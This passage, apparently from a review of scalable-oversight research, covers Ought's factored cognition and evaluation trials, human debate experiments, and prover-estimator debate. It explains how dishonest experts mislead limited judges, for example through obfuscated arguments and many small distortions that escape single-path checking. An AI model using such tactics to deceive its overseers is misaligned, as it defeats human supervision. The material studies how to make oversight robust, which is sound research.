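Oracles may also give answers that are too good. An oracle who has read everything can guess why someone is asking and add a useful detail that a worker who saw only the question would leave out. Harth worried about this missing context, so an oracle who supplies it removes one of the difficulties the experiment is supposed to test.

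### The cost of splitting

Ought estimated that reading questions one person could answer in five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours in Mosaic. That is at least 12 times as long if the shortest times are compared with each other, or the longest with each other. Other pairings put the minimum between 6 times (an hour instead of ten minutes) and 24 times (two hours instead of five minutes).

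The true overhead could be larger still if the one to two hours are time on the clock rather than working time. In the second trial, seven to ten participants worked on five questions at once, an average of 1.4 to 2 people per question. At that rate, a question that took one to two hours on the clock used 1.4 to 4 hours of work. The same calculation, comparing the shortest times with each other and the longest with each other, gives an overhead of about 17 to 24.

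An overhead of 12 would make the method useless for most human organisations, since few employers would pay for two hours of work to get ten minutes' worth. It matters much less for the alignment plan. Once a model can imitate a worker, running it 12 times as often may be reasonable if the result is work that people can inspect or that no single worker could do.

How the overhead changes as tasks get longer matters more. A task 1,000 times as long as a ten-minute reading question keeps one person busy for about 167 hours. If the overhead stays at 12, a tree needs 2,000 hours, about one working year. If the overhead grows in proportion to the length of the task, it reaches 12,000, and the tree needs two million hours, or a thousand working years. The Mosaic trials can't show which case is right because almost all the questions were of the same kind and about the same length.

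Practice could also reduce the overhead. In both series, Ought concluded that it needed regular groups whose members could develop strategies together. It was confident that the Mosaic participants could learn to answer SAT reading questions reliably with somewhat more practice and more time per question. Overall, it found factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and thought the trials probably hadn't reached the hardest part of the problem.

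### Comparisons that neither series made

Ought described both series as exploratory, and neither had a proper control group. To measure how much Relay hinders people, an experimenter could randomly assign puzzles to relays and to individuals with similar skills, and let all of them work until they finished. Without such a comparison, it is also unclear how much Mosaic hinders people. SAT reading questions have four possible answers, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and the number of correct answers means little unless you know how well one person would do in 90 seconds.

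Other comparisons could show why relays are less effective. The Relay participant said that taking over from someone else felt a lot like returning to one of their own projects after a break. If one person worked on a puzzle in ten-minute turns a week apart, with only their notes to go on, you could see how much of the loss comes from interruptions and how much from changing people. You could also ask 41 people to spend ten minutes each on the same puzzle without notes from the others. If at least one of them solved it as often as a 41-player relay did, the notes would have contributed nothing.

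Both series also used tasks that a capable person could finish alone in 90 minutes or less. A tree that solves such a task may meet the first standard, but it can't show that splitting lets people do anything they couldn't do alone with more time. So at best, the experiments measured how much was lost by splitting tasks that one person could do alone.

These experiments' failures are also hard to interpret. In a discussion of Harth's textbook test, one commenter said that a few people probably couldn't solve the hardest exercises without extra tricks, such as software that reuses earlier steps, but that the alignment plan might work anyway. On this view, Ought chose ambitious tests because a success would support a case for safety, and a failure wouldn't show that factored cognition was impossible. Even Mosaic's much easier questions took more time than the trials allowed. Ought found that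 any interestingly complex task would need an extremely large tree, which was one reason it turned to factored evaluation in 2019.

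## Experiments in which people judged an answer piece by piece

In March 2019, Ought switched from asking people to build answers in small pieces to asking them to judge, piece by piece, answers that someone else had written, a method called factored evaluation. Instead of listing the nouns in a sentence, for example, participants would choose the better of two proposed answers.

One of Ought's four reasons for the change was that a tree of beginners doesn't need to work out an answer that experts can already give. The same applies to AI models that have learned a whole task at once, by methods nobody can follow. People can use such a model's answers as long as they can tell the good ones from the bad. A tree of judges therefore has less to do than a tree of authors. The final answer can be as good as the best one that any expert or model offers, even if no judge could have written it.

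Ought also argued that judging an answer is often easier than producing it, and gave the example of a Sudoku. Judging a Sudoku is easy to split up. A finished grid is correct if every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and the starting digits haven't changed. So 27 people could each check one row, column or box while one more checks the starting digits, and none of them would need to know how to solve a Sudoku. But most open-ended questions don't come with such a list of checks, so the judges have to work out what to check.

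Another reason was the size of the trees the 2018 trials would have needed. Ought could have had oracles answer most of the questions, leaving participants only the hardest branches. But if an opponent chose those branches, and won by finding one where splitting the question failed, the experiment would already be close to a contest over whether an answer is right.

Ought's last reason was that factored evaluation can help train models. Examples of good answers are enough if a model can copy them exactly, but otherwise the developer needs a way to tell which imperfect answer is better. Suppose a person writes, "The reviewer admires the drumming but finds the lyrics thin." One model writes, "The reviewer admires the lyrics but finds the drumming thin," and another writes, "The critic likes the drummer." The first model uses the same words as the person but reverses the meaning. A measure that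 counts shared words would reward its answer, while a human judge would prefer the second. Factored evaluation supplies that judgment, which the developer can use as a reward.

### The Pitchfork game

The new experiments tested whether a person who knows little can supervise experts who know more and have longer to think. Ought created this gap using album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge has to decide what the reviewer thinks of the album, but can read at most 650 characters (about 110 words) and so never sees the whole review. An honest expert and a malicious expert can both read all of it, and each gives the judge an answer. The malicious expert tries to make the judge accept a wrong answer that sounds plausible.

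The judge can ask up to six questions before choosing. Both experts answer each question, and a different judge decides which reply is honest. That judge has the same reading limit and can ask further questions, which go to more judges. The experts can't misquote the text or misstate where a passage appears, but they can lie about anything else.

Suppose the honest expert says the reviewer finds the album skilful but dull, and the malicious expert says the reviewer loves it. The judge asks what the reviewer thinks of the songs. The honest expert replies that the reviewer thinks they all sound alike, and the malicious expert replies that the reviewer finds them irresistible. A second judge has to settle this smaller dispute and asks each expert for the best supporting sentence. The malicious expert quotes a real sentence containing the word "irresistible", so a third judge may have to find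 out whether the reviewer meant it sarcastically. The questions end when a judge chooses a reply without asking anything.

The honest expert can answer every question truthfully, while the malicious expert has to defend something false somewhere. If the judges at the bottom choose correctly, the judges above them can rely on the replies they receive, and so on up to the original question. Mistakes also pass upward. If the third judge misses the sarcasm, the second probably concludes that the reviewer loves the songs, and the first then probably concludes that the reviewer loves the album.

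Ought wanted the honest answer to win however skilful the liar was, but people might not think of the best lies. Rohin Shah explained in the Alignment Newsletter that the experiments therefore gave the malicious expert many advantages over the honest one, to imitate a much more powerful deceiver. This makes a win for the honest expert more impressive, but it also makes a loss harder to interpret, because the judges might have coped with a weaker opponent.

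By October 2019, Ought had more than 60 participants, who together worked over 150 hours a week. They worked more hours each week than participants had spent in total on Relay and Mosaic combined. But Ought said it hadn't yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably on these reviews.

### Strategies that players didn't find

Ought had expected good strategies to emerge if many people played the game, tried to win and received feedback. Participants developed some interesting tactics, but many depended on the exact rules of the game or on the way people write album reviews, and Ought wanted strategies that would also work for other open-ended questions. It concluded that a few people would have to work full time on developing such strategies, preferably people who knew some probability and logic.

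Participants and staff wrote down several strategies:

- In "Claim Validation", the judge splits each answer into separate claims and asks the experts for evidence for each.
- In "Malicious Credences", the judge asks both experts how likely each answer is to be better, which parts are likely to mislead, and what evidence would help most.
- In a strategy by Christiano and William Saunders, the judge always asks what procedure to use for comparing the answers, and then follows it.
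- In "Factored Justification", each expert sets out a complete argument in a standard format before the judges start checking.

Asking for a procedure is like asking "How should I approach this question?", which Christiano hoped an adult in HCH would know to do. In the game, however, the malicious expert also proposes a procedure, so a judge who can't yet tell which answer is honest has to work out which procedure is honest. Ought thought that none of the strategies was sufficient on its own, though all of them might lead to something better.

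Shah thought the difficulty of finding strategies suggested that training the people who will oversee AI systems is particularly important. He had also expected Relay players to need a long time to develop clever methods. The Pitchfork game supports that expectation, since many more hours of play hadn't solved the problem. But Shah thought the experiments were still too exploratory to support any big conclusions.

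### A tree that didn't finish

The Pitchfork trees also became very large, although judging was supposed to need smaller trees than answering. In an extreme case, participants worked on one tree for more than two months without reaching a decision on the original question. By then the tree had 42 subquestions, and 22 people had completed or worked on 195 assignments.

Forty-two subquestions isn't many by the standards of the theory. If every judge asks all six questions, the first two levels produce 6 + 36 = 42, and a third adds 216. Ought could find out whether a strategy led to the right answer only if trees finished, so it introduced a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch.

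In this version, the two experts agree to explore only one path from the original question to the bottom of the tree, and they accept each other's answers everywhere else. A full tree with three levels below the original question has 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 subquestions, while a single path has three. The experts can choose the path sensibly because both have read the review and know where they disagree. If the whole dispute depends on whether one sentence is sarcastic, the judges don't need to consider the drumming.

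The shortcut works less well when a wrong answer contains many small distortions. Suppose the malicious expert slightly exaggerates the reviewer's praise for each of ten songs. Whichever song the experts choose to discuss, the judge sees only a small difference in wording, but together the ten exaggerations turn a lukewarm review into an enthusiastic one. Proposals to train AI systems through debate face the same difficulty because they also follow a single line of argument.

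Participants also made avoidable mistakes, such as misreading a question, that let the malicious expert win. Ought planned to reduce these mistakes by ensembling. It also decided to have its staff design the strategies and to test them on very small trees first.

### Claims about film reviews

Ought described the resulting experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). As in Factored Justification, experts set out the whole argument beforehand and each judge saw one step of it, whereas a judge in a debate usually sees the entire exchange before choosing a winner. The judges no longer asked questions.

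For each argument, an expert read a randomly chosen review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a "root claim" about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or equally sure that it was false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, even if it was false. Another expert chose quotations from the review to rebut each step.

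Ought made three versions of each of these "claim trees":

- At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim.
- At depth 1, they also saw quotations that supported the root claim and quotations that undermined it.
- At depth 2, the root claim rested on several subclaims, and each subclaim had its own supporting quotations and rebuttals.

At depth 2, some judges saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the root claim with the subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was, assuming all the subclaims were true. The judges who saw quotations could read up to 200 characters of support and 200 of rebuttal. A review might have 5,000 characters, in which case they saw at most 8% of it.

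Ought combined the judgments with a weakest-link rule, under which the group accepted a root claim only if it considered every step valid. This rule suits an argument in which every subclaim is necessary. But if an expert adds a poor fourth subclaim to three that already prove a true claim, the group rejects the claim.

At least four people judged each step, and they often disagreed. To decide whether a step was valid, Ought took a percentile of their estimates and checked whether it exceeded a cut-off. For example, if four judges put the chance that a claim is true at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A low percentile gives the most sceptical judges more influence than the median (the 50th percentile) would.

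Ought built 51 claim trees and had enough judgments on every step of 49 of them, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. The judges made 2,722 judgments of these trees, including 1,552 at depth 2, where the trees had 207 steps, or about four per tree.

### How well the judges did

At depth 0, the judges had no evidence and could only guess. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they were right about only 20 of the 51 claims.

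Ought measured accuracy, the share of all claims that the group classified correctly; precision, the share of accepted claims that were true; and recall, the share of true claims that the group accepted. It cared most about precision, because the main danger is accepting a false claim. For each depth, it chose the percentile and cut-off that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%.

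| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Cut-off | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, although Ought said it had restricted the analysis to 49. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

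At depth 2, the group was right about 34 of 49 claims. Someone who called every claim false would have been right about 25. With p = 34/49, n = 49 and z = 1.96, Wilson's formula for a 95% confidence interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

gives a range of about 55% to 80%. So if Ought had fixed its method in advance, the results would suggest that the judges really did better than chance, but leave a great deal of doubt about how much better.

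However, Ought chose the percentiles and cut-offs after seeing the data, and the interval doesn't account for this. There are about 10,000 combinations of whole-number percentiles and cut-offs, and some will fit any set of 49 trees well by luck. At depth 0, for example, the judges had no evidence and were guessing, but the best combination still gave them perfect precision because the two claims it accepted happened to be true.

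Depth 2 scored much lower with other combinations of percentile and cut-off. With the 25th percentile and a cut-off of 50%, accuracy was 0.59 and precision 0.60. With the 50th percentile and a cut-off of 75%, accuracy was 0.55, or 27 claims out of 49. Ought had set a cut-off before the experiment, but said it didn't help because the set-up had changed too much since the work it was based on. A fairer test would have been to choose the combination using half the trees and measure accuracy on the other half.

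There is better evidence that the judgments were related to whether a claim was true. Ought took the 25th percentile of the judgments for each step, then found the lowest of these values in each tree. That value was below 25% in nine of the 25 trees with false claims, but in only one of the 24 with true claims. If weak steps were unrelated to whether a claim was true, a split at least this uneven in the expected direction would occur about once in 160 times. Ought may also have chosen the 25% cutoff after seeing the results, but it is a round number, and Ought didn't tune it to maximise a score.

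The experiment gives almost no evidence that a larger tree helps. The group classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly at depth 2, and would have classified about 32 correctly if it had been only as accurate as at depth 1. An experimenter would need roughly 1,600 trees at each depth to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Some judges at depth 2 could also read more text than any judge at depth 1. Ought said that its results didn't show whether the two depths differ significantly.

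This comparison matters for the first standard because a judge at depth 1 does the whole task in one session, with the experts' quotations to help, while depth 2 splits the same task among several judges. The study therefore doesn't show that splitting the task let people do more than they could in one session. It couldn't test the higher standards, because Ought counted a claim as true if an expert thought so after a few minutes reading the review, and the tree could at best agree with that expert.

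### Why averaging didn't work

The judges tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert who wrote the claim knew it was false. Some true claims convinced nearly everyone, but no false claim struck nearly everyone as false. If Ought had used the average judgment, it would have accepted more false claims.

People share the same mistake here, so adding voters doesn't remove it. The depth-2 settings deal with this by giving most weight to the most sceptical judge. With seven or eight judgments per step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest judgment, so one person's very low estimate can make the whole claim fail.

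That rule becomes harsher as trees grow. An average depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments, and 42% of the true claims survived. If the judgments were independent, about 97% of them must have been high enough. With ten times as many judgments of the same quality, only about one true claim in 6,000 would survive. Ought hoped that trees of depth 5 would eventually be more reliable than trees of depth 2, but the deeper trees would need far more consistent judges or a more forgiving rule.

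The precision of 0.91 also depends on the share of claims that are true, which was about half in this experiment. The group accepted 42% of true claims and 4% of false ones. If only one claim in ten were true, the same rates would lead it to accept about 42 true claims and 36 false ones out of 1,000, and precision would fall to 0.54. The 0.91 figure is also uncertain because it is based on only 11 accepted claims.

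### Context that doesn't fit in a quotation

To see why the judges went wrong, Ought examined the mistakes they made with the 25th percentile and a cut-off of 50%. It counted nine false claims that the group accepted, although the precision it reported for this setting implies eight. One was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". Two quotations supported it:

- "activists are rich kids angry at their parents"
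- "becomes a movie about slumming brats"

The reviewer was insulting immature people in their twenties by calling them kids and brats, but someone who reads only these words could easily imagine teenagers. Other remarks in the review made their age clear, such as the mention that one of the activists was a college graduate. The rebutting expert knew this but couldn't find a short quotation that conveyed it.

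Suppose the two quotations make the claim 75% likely, which is odds of 3 to 1, and five remarks scattered through the review each halve the odds. Anyone who reads all five ends up with odds of 3 to 32, so the claim is less than 9% likely. If only one remark fits into the rebuttal, the judge ends up with odds of 3 to 2 and wrongly concludes that the claim is 60% likely, despite reasoning correctly from the evidence provided.

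A larger tree might solve this problem. Ought suggested letting experts write rebuttals as claims with their own supporting evidence. The rebutting expert could then say, "The activists are adults," and support this with five subclaims, one for each remark. Different judges would check the subclaims, and another judge would weigh them together. Ought hadn't tried this and didn't know whether it would work.

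In another case, the evidence was missing altogether. The root claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, described its politically charged reception and was excited that it was spreading. The reviewer was actually glad to see the film's artistic treatment of history spread. The subclaims sound convincing, but they don't show which aspect of the film the reviewer was glad about. The rebutting expert could see the gap but was allowed to reply only with quotations, which can't show that something is missing.

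Ought believed that missing evidence of this kind contributed to eight of the nine mistakes. It also found that individual steps were often too complex, which affected eight of the nine as well. Judges had to weigh fine points of wording or decide how far a rebuttal weakened a quotation. Ought had divided the arguments into steps, but many of the steps still contained most of the difficulty.

With the same settings, the group also rejected 12 true claims. In eight of these cases, the expert who built the argument made a mistake that contributed substantially to the rejection. In others, the review supported the claim only indirectly. One reviewer praised a film by describing a decent woman's bad day, from the racist at the nursing home where she works to the stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but hardly any single sentence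 does, so listing the remarks separately helps less here than with the activists.

Some of these mistakes may not have been the judges' fault. In three of the nine cases where they accepted a "false" claim, Ought decided afterwards that the claim wasn't necessarily false. Five of the 12 rejected "true" claims were ambiguous. Better claims might have improved the results.

Other features of the study probably made the task easier. Ought's own employees wrote the claims, knew what the experiment was for and had instructions to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. The claims also stayed close to the text, because small trees can't support long chains of inference. We therefore can't tell from the results how well the method works on claims chosen by someone else. Some participants also judged several steps of the same tree, which could give them context they weren't supposed to have, though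 Ought tried to prevent this and excluded judgments that participants said were affected.

### Why the experiments with people stopped

Ought ended its report with plans to judge claims about whole collections of books, and eventually to let beginners check experts' arguments in fields the beginners knew nothing about. Evans (2020) announced the results on a discussion forum in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later asked there whether this was the final update, since the results didn't seem conclusive and the further experiments hadn't appeared. He also asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment plans of this kind, but nobody replied in the thread.

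The report, published in January 2020, is the last update on experiments with people that Ought lists on its *Updates* page. When Ought announced its next project, it said it had finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, so they were already over when the report came out.

Lack of money is unlikely to have been the reason. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* states that the grant-maker recommended $1,593,333 for Ought in the same month, which Ought could use for any of its work. It describes Ought as an organisation that did research on factored cognition. Ought's next listed update announced that it had raised $3.8 million in donations.

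Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) introduced its new project, Elicit, a tool that helped people make forecasts. Ought wanted to make good reasoning available to everyone, and wrote that human work was "too expensive" for this. It still thought AI systems would probably need factored cognition, factored evaluation or debate to exceed human performance on hard qualitative questions, but described all three as "yet unproven".

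Ought gave its clearest explanation in an online question-and-answer session (its *AMA*) in August 2022, when it was already using language models for this kind of work. It said that choosing the right task for the early experiments had felt about as hard as choosing the right way to split it. It had tried SAT questions, film reviews and other tasks without a clear idea of how anyone would eventually use the method. The findings "seemed brittle" and depended heavily on the task, so Ought doubted they would hold up in practice.

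Ought also said that when an experiment failed, it was hard to know whether the method didn't work or a simpler task would have tested it better. In the film review experiments, for example, the judges may have rejected true claims because the claims were ambiguous, because the experts argued badly, because the trees were too small or because nobody can judge a review in fragments. Ought had proposed remedies for the first three, but it stopped before testing any of them on people.

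## Experiments in which a judge followed one line of a debate

Ought's trees became too large to finish even when people only had to judge answers. Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, avoids this problem by having the judge follow a single path through the tree. Two debaters who know the subject give competing answers, then take turns making short statements. A judge who knows much less decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In the original proposal the debaters are AI systems in training, but experimenters can use people instead. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

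In one of the proposal's examples, Alice argues for a holiday in Alaska and Bob for one in Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's weather, which a full comparison would include. But if Alice had a stronger objection to Bali, she would have raised it, so her choice is evidence that the objections she left out are no stronger.

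Counting primes shows how much work this can save. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26, and has to give a separate count for each half of any range that Bob challenges. Her counts must add up, so at least one half must have a wrong count, and Bob challenges that half next:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | 26 | 25 |
| 50 to 99 | 11 | 10 |
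| 75 to 99 | 5 | 4 |
| 88 to 99 | 3 | 2 |
| 88 to 93 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 to 93 | 1 | 0 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

After Bob has chosen six times, the dispute depends on whether 91 is prime. The judge divides it by 7, gets 13 and rules against Alice. With a billion numbers, Bob would have to choose about 30 times, and the judge would still check only one number.

Debate works on a question only if the judge can understand every step of an argument for the true answer, and the honest debater can find the false step in the opponent's argument, as Bob does with the primes. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, treat the first condition as another form of the factored cognition hypothesis. Experiments on debate therefore test whether hard questions divide into checkable steps, without anyone having to build the whole tree. They don't test whether beginners could find those steps themselves, because the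 debaters already know the subject.

### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate with people in every role. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which one person honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and another defended a wrong one. The puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics* and required an understanding of concepts but little calculation. One puzzle is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because the cube pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into almost exactly that weight of water. But a judge who doesn't know why things float could easily believe a clever, wrong argument about the bubble.

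The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate, which is about the length of a session. It chose this target, rather than a statistical comparison with judges who saw no debate, because it wanted honesty to have an obvious advantage and because the target was quicker to measure.

In the first debates, people wrote freely. These debates didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or ask a new one. Both sides often repeated their best points instead of narrowing the disagreement.

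The team then made the debaters follow a single branch. In each round, each debater supported their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and raised objections to the other's argument. The next round was about one disputed objection, and whoever won the last round won the debate. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

Short statements created a new problem, because the dishonest debater could wait to see which meaning of an ambiguous word was most useful. The team addressed this with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, and if its answer contradicts what the opponent says later, the debater can show the judge both. With human debaters, one substitute for the copy was a teammate of the opponent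 who had read only the earlier part of the debate. The teammate could answer well only if the opponent had left clear notes, as in Relay.

### A mistake that neither debater can find

These rules dealt with several kinds of trickery but not with what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument. This is a long argument that both debaters know leads to a false conclusion, although neither can say which step is wrong.

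A variation on one of their examples shows how this differs from counting primes. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A mathematical test can prove that it isn't prime without finding a factor, so both debaters know that it has a factor no larger than its square root. The dishonest debater picks a number X below the square root and claims that there is no factor up to X and none between X and the square root. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Anyone who could always tell could find a factor by halving the range about 1,000 times.

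Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular trick to fool judges, who could learn that factoring is much harder than proving that a number isn't prime. They were more worried about a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first step is wrong. If A is true, the second step is wrong, because F is false. So exactly one step is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one. The debater can then defend each step with two more steps in the same way. After seven rounds there are 128 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and each is more than 99% likely to be correct.

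Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. If the honest debater picks a step to challenge, the judge will find it correct 99 times out of 100. A judge who accepts any argument in which nobody has found a mistake will therefore nearly always rule for the dishonest debater.

Checking more steps helps very slowly. Suppose the judge starts out thinking that the argument is equally likely to have no false steps or exactly one. If a randomly chosen step turns out to be correct, the chance that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.3%. If k steps are correct, it is

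1 / (1 + (1 − k/100)).

After finding 50 steps correct, the judge can be 67% sure that the argument is right, and being 95% sure requires checking 95 steps. At ten minutes per step, this takes almost 16 hours, so following one path saves almost no time. If the argument could be wrong only when at least ten steps were false, finding 25 randomly chosen steps correct would be enough for 95% confidence.

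The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments for the physics puzzles, and less than half of each tree already contained around 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to rule for the honest debater on a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

They found they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. A commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically. The trials show that a small group of debaters repeatedly got stuck, but not how often experts in general would.

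The result also weakens the theoretical case for debate. The proof that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify. Experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer even when they couldn't write out a complete argument for it that a layperson could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same gap for AI systems, whose reasoning may be short even when a version that people can judge would be impossibly long.

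A tree of workers has the same weakness. Someone near the top may split a question into subquestions that look reasonable but that nobody below can answer correctly. Barnes explained in the comments that you can't always tell such a tree from a good one without examining all of it.

### Reading questions with and without debate

Later experiments used questions about short stories, and the debaters' advantage was having read them. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 professional writers argued for the right or the wrong answer to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to choose an answer and could look at the story during that time.

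Seeing the quotations made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't help. For about half of the questions, accuracy was 68.0% with only the story, 73.3% with the story and quotations, and 71.7% with the arguments as well. The pattern was the same for the other questions. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

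Neither writer had responded to the other, so the researchers added a second turn of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They kept the 16 best judges from a pilot study and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. The rebuttals made no significant difference. Strongly encouraging judges to abstain when unsure reduced wrong answers whether or not they saw arguments.

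In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a different result with questions from the same collection. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Judges saw only what the debaters wrote and quoted from the story. They could ask questions and continue for as many rounds as they liked, though further rounds slightly lowered their score. For comparison, other sessions used a "consultancy", in which the judge talked to a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

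| Study | What the judge could read | Accuracy in the comparison condition | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Story for 90 seconds, with quotations | 73.3%, without arguments | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Story and quotations, for up to five minutes | 74.8%, without arguments | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | Only the experts' statements and quotations | 74%, with one expert | 84% |

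(The one-turn figures are for the half of the questions described above.)

The improvement from 74% to 84% is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 21 percentage points. The researchers also introduced consultancy partway through the study, and the group of debaters changed over time, so the two conditions weren't perfectly matched.

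Several differences in design could explain why only one team found a benefit. Michael and colleagues point out that their debaters always had to expect another challenge, while Parrish's writers knew the exchange would end after one or two turns. No one can rebut a misleading claim made in the last turn. Judges who could ask questions could also make the debaters address whatever confused them. Judges who can skim the story may learn more from it than from two people trying to persuade them.

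The studies also compared debate with different baselines. Parrish's team tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the relevant quotations. Michael's team tested whether a second expert helps a judge who would otherwise depend on one expert who lies half the time. Debate could easily fail the first test and pass the second. In the consultancies, where the judge heard from only one expert, dishonest experts fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the judges' mistakes, the judge had failed to get important evidence from the consultant, which an opponent can supply in a debate.

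It is less clear whether the arguments contributed much beyond the quotations. Debates revealed less of the story than consultancies did, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%, so the amount of quotation can't explain the benefit. But the benefit might come from having both sides choose the quotations. An experimenter could test this by showing some judges the quotations from a debate without the arguments.

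Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. Their debates averaged only 2.7 rounds, and a direct quotation from the story can settle many disagreements. A physics puzzle has no text to quote, and its judges may not understand the concepts in the argument. The reading experiments therefore show that debate can make up for not having seen the evidence, which is easier than making up for not having studied a subject.

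Even with debate, the judges' accuracy was 8.5 percentage points below the researchers' estimate of the highest possible. Many of their mistakes looked avoidable. In 46% of the mistakes, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 25%, the judge had stopped after one round. By the three standards, debate improved on what a judge can do in a short session, but the same judge could probably have done at least as well by reading the story.

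The judges also began with no strong opinion about the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on factual claims that people disagree about. Debate again led to better judgments than consultancy, and human judges were right 70.1% of the time. Language models that played people with particular backgrounds and views were right up to 78.5% of the time.

### Prover-estimator debate

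Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a theoretical answer to obfuscated arguments. In their protocol, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true and no longer has to find the false step. Alice then has to pick a subclaim for which Bob's probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches a claim a person can judge.

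In the example with 100 steps, Bob can say that each step is 99% likely to be true. Suppose, to simplify the scoring, that a true step counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and that Alice wins or loses the difference from Bob's probability. If she says that 99% is too low for some step, she gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. She doesn't know which step is false, so her expected gain is

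0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Alice also gains nothing on average by saying that 99% is too high. Obfuscation no longer helps her, because not knowing where the mistake is now hurts her as much as it hurts Bob.

The drawback is that some sound arguments fail too. Suppose all 100 steps are true, but Bob dishonestly gives each one a 99% probability and insists that there is a mistake somewhere. Whichever step Alice picks, she can show only that he is wrong by one percentage point. The protocol therefore requires her argument to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims mustn't greatly affect the conclusion.

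An argument is much more stable if it has 100 separate pieces of evidence and needs only 60 of them to hold. To deny the conclusion outright, Bob has to say that at least 41 pieces fail, so the probabilities he gives them can't average more than 59%. If all the evidence is good, Alice can pick a piece that he has underestimated by at least 41 percentage points.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can always win if she can find a stable way to divide the problem into subproblems she can solve. They also prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated, and that he needs only about as much computing power as she does. So without stability, the protocol is still safe but may reject true answers. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability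 incorrectly.

The proofs assume that people judge the simplest claims correctly, and they don't show how many important questions have stable arguments. A mathematical proof in its usual form doesn't look stable, since one false lemma can ruin it. An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids obfuscation without requiring stability, but it gives up the main advantage of following a single path because the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that people can judge.

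In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou were the first to train language models on the full prover-estimator game, using long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report problems with the models' incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Debates between AI models

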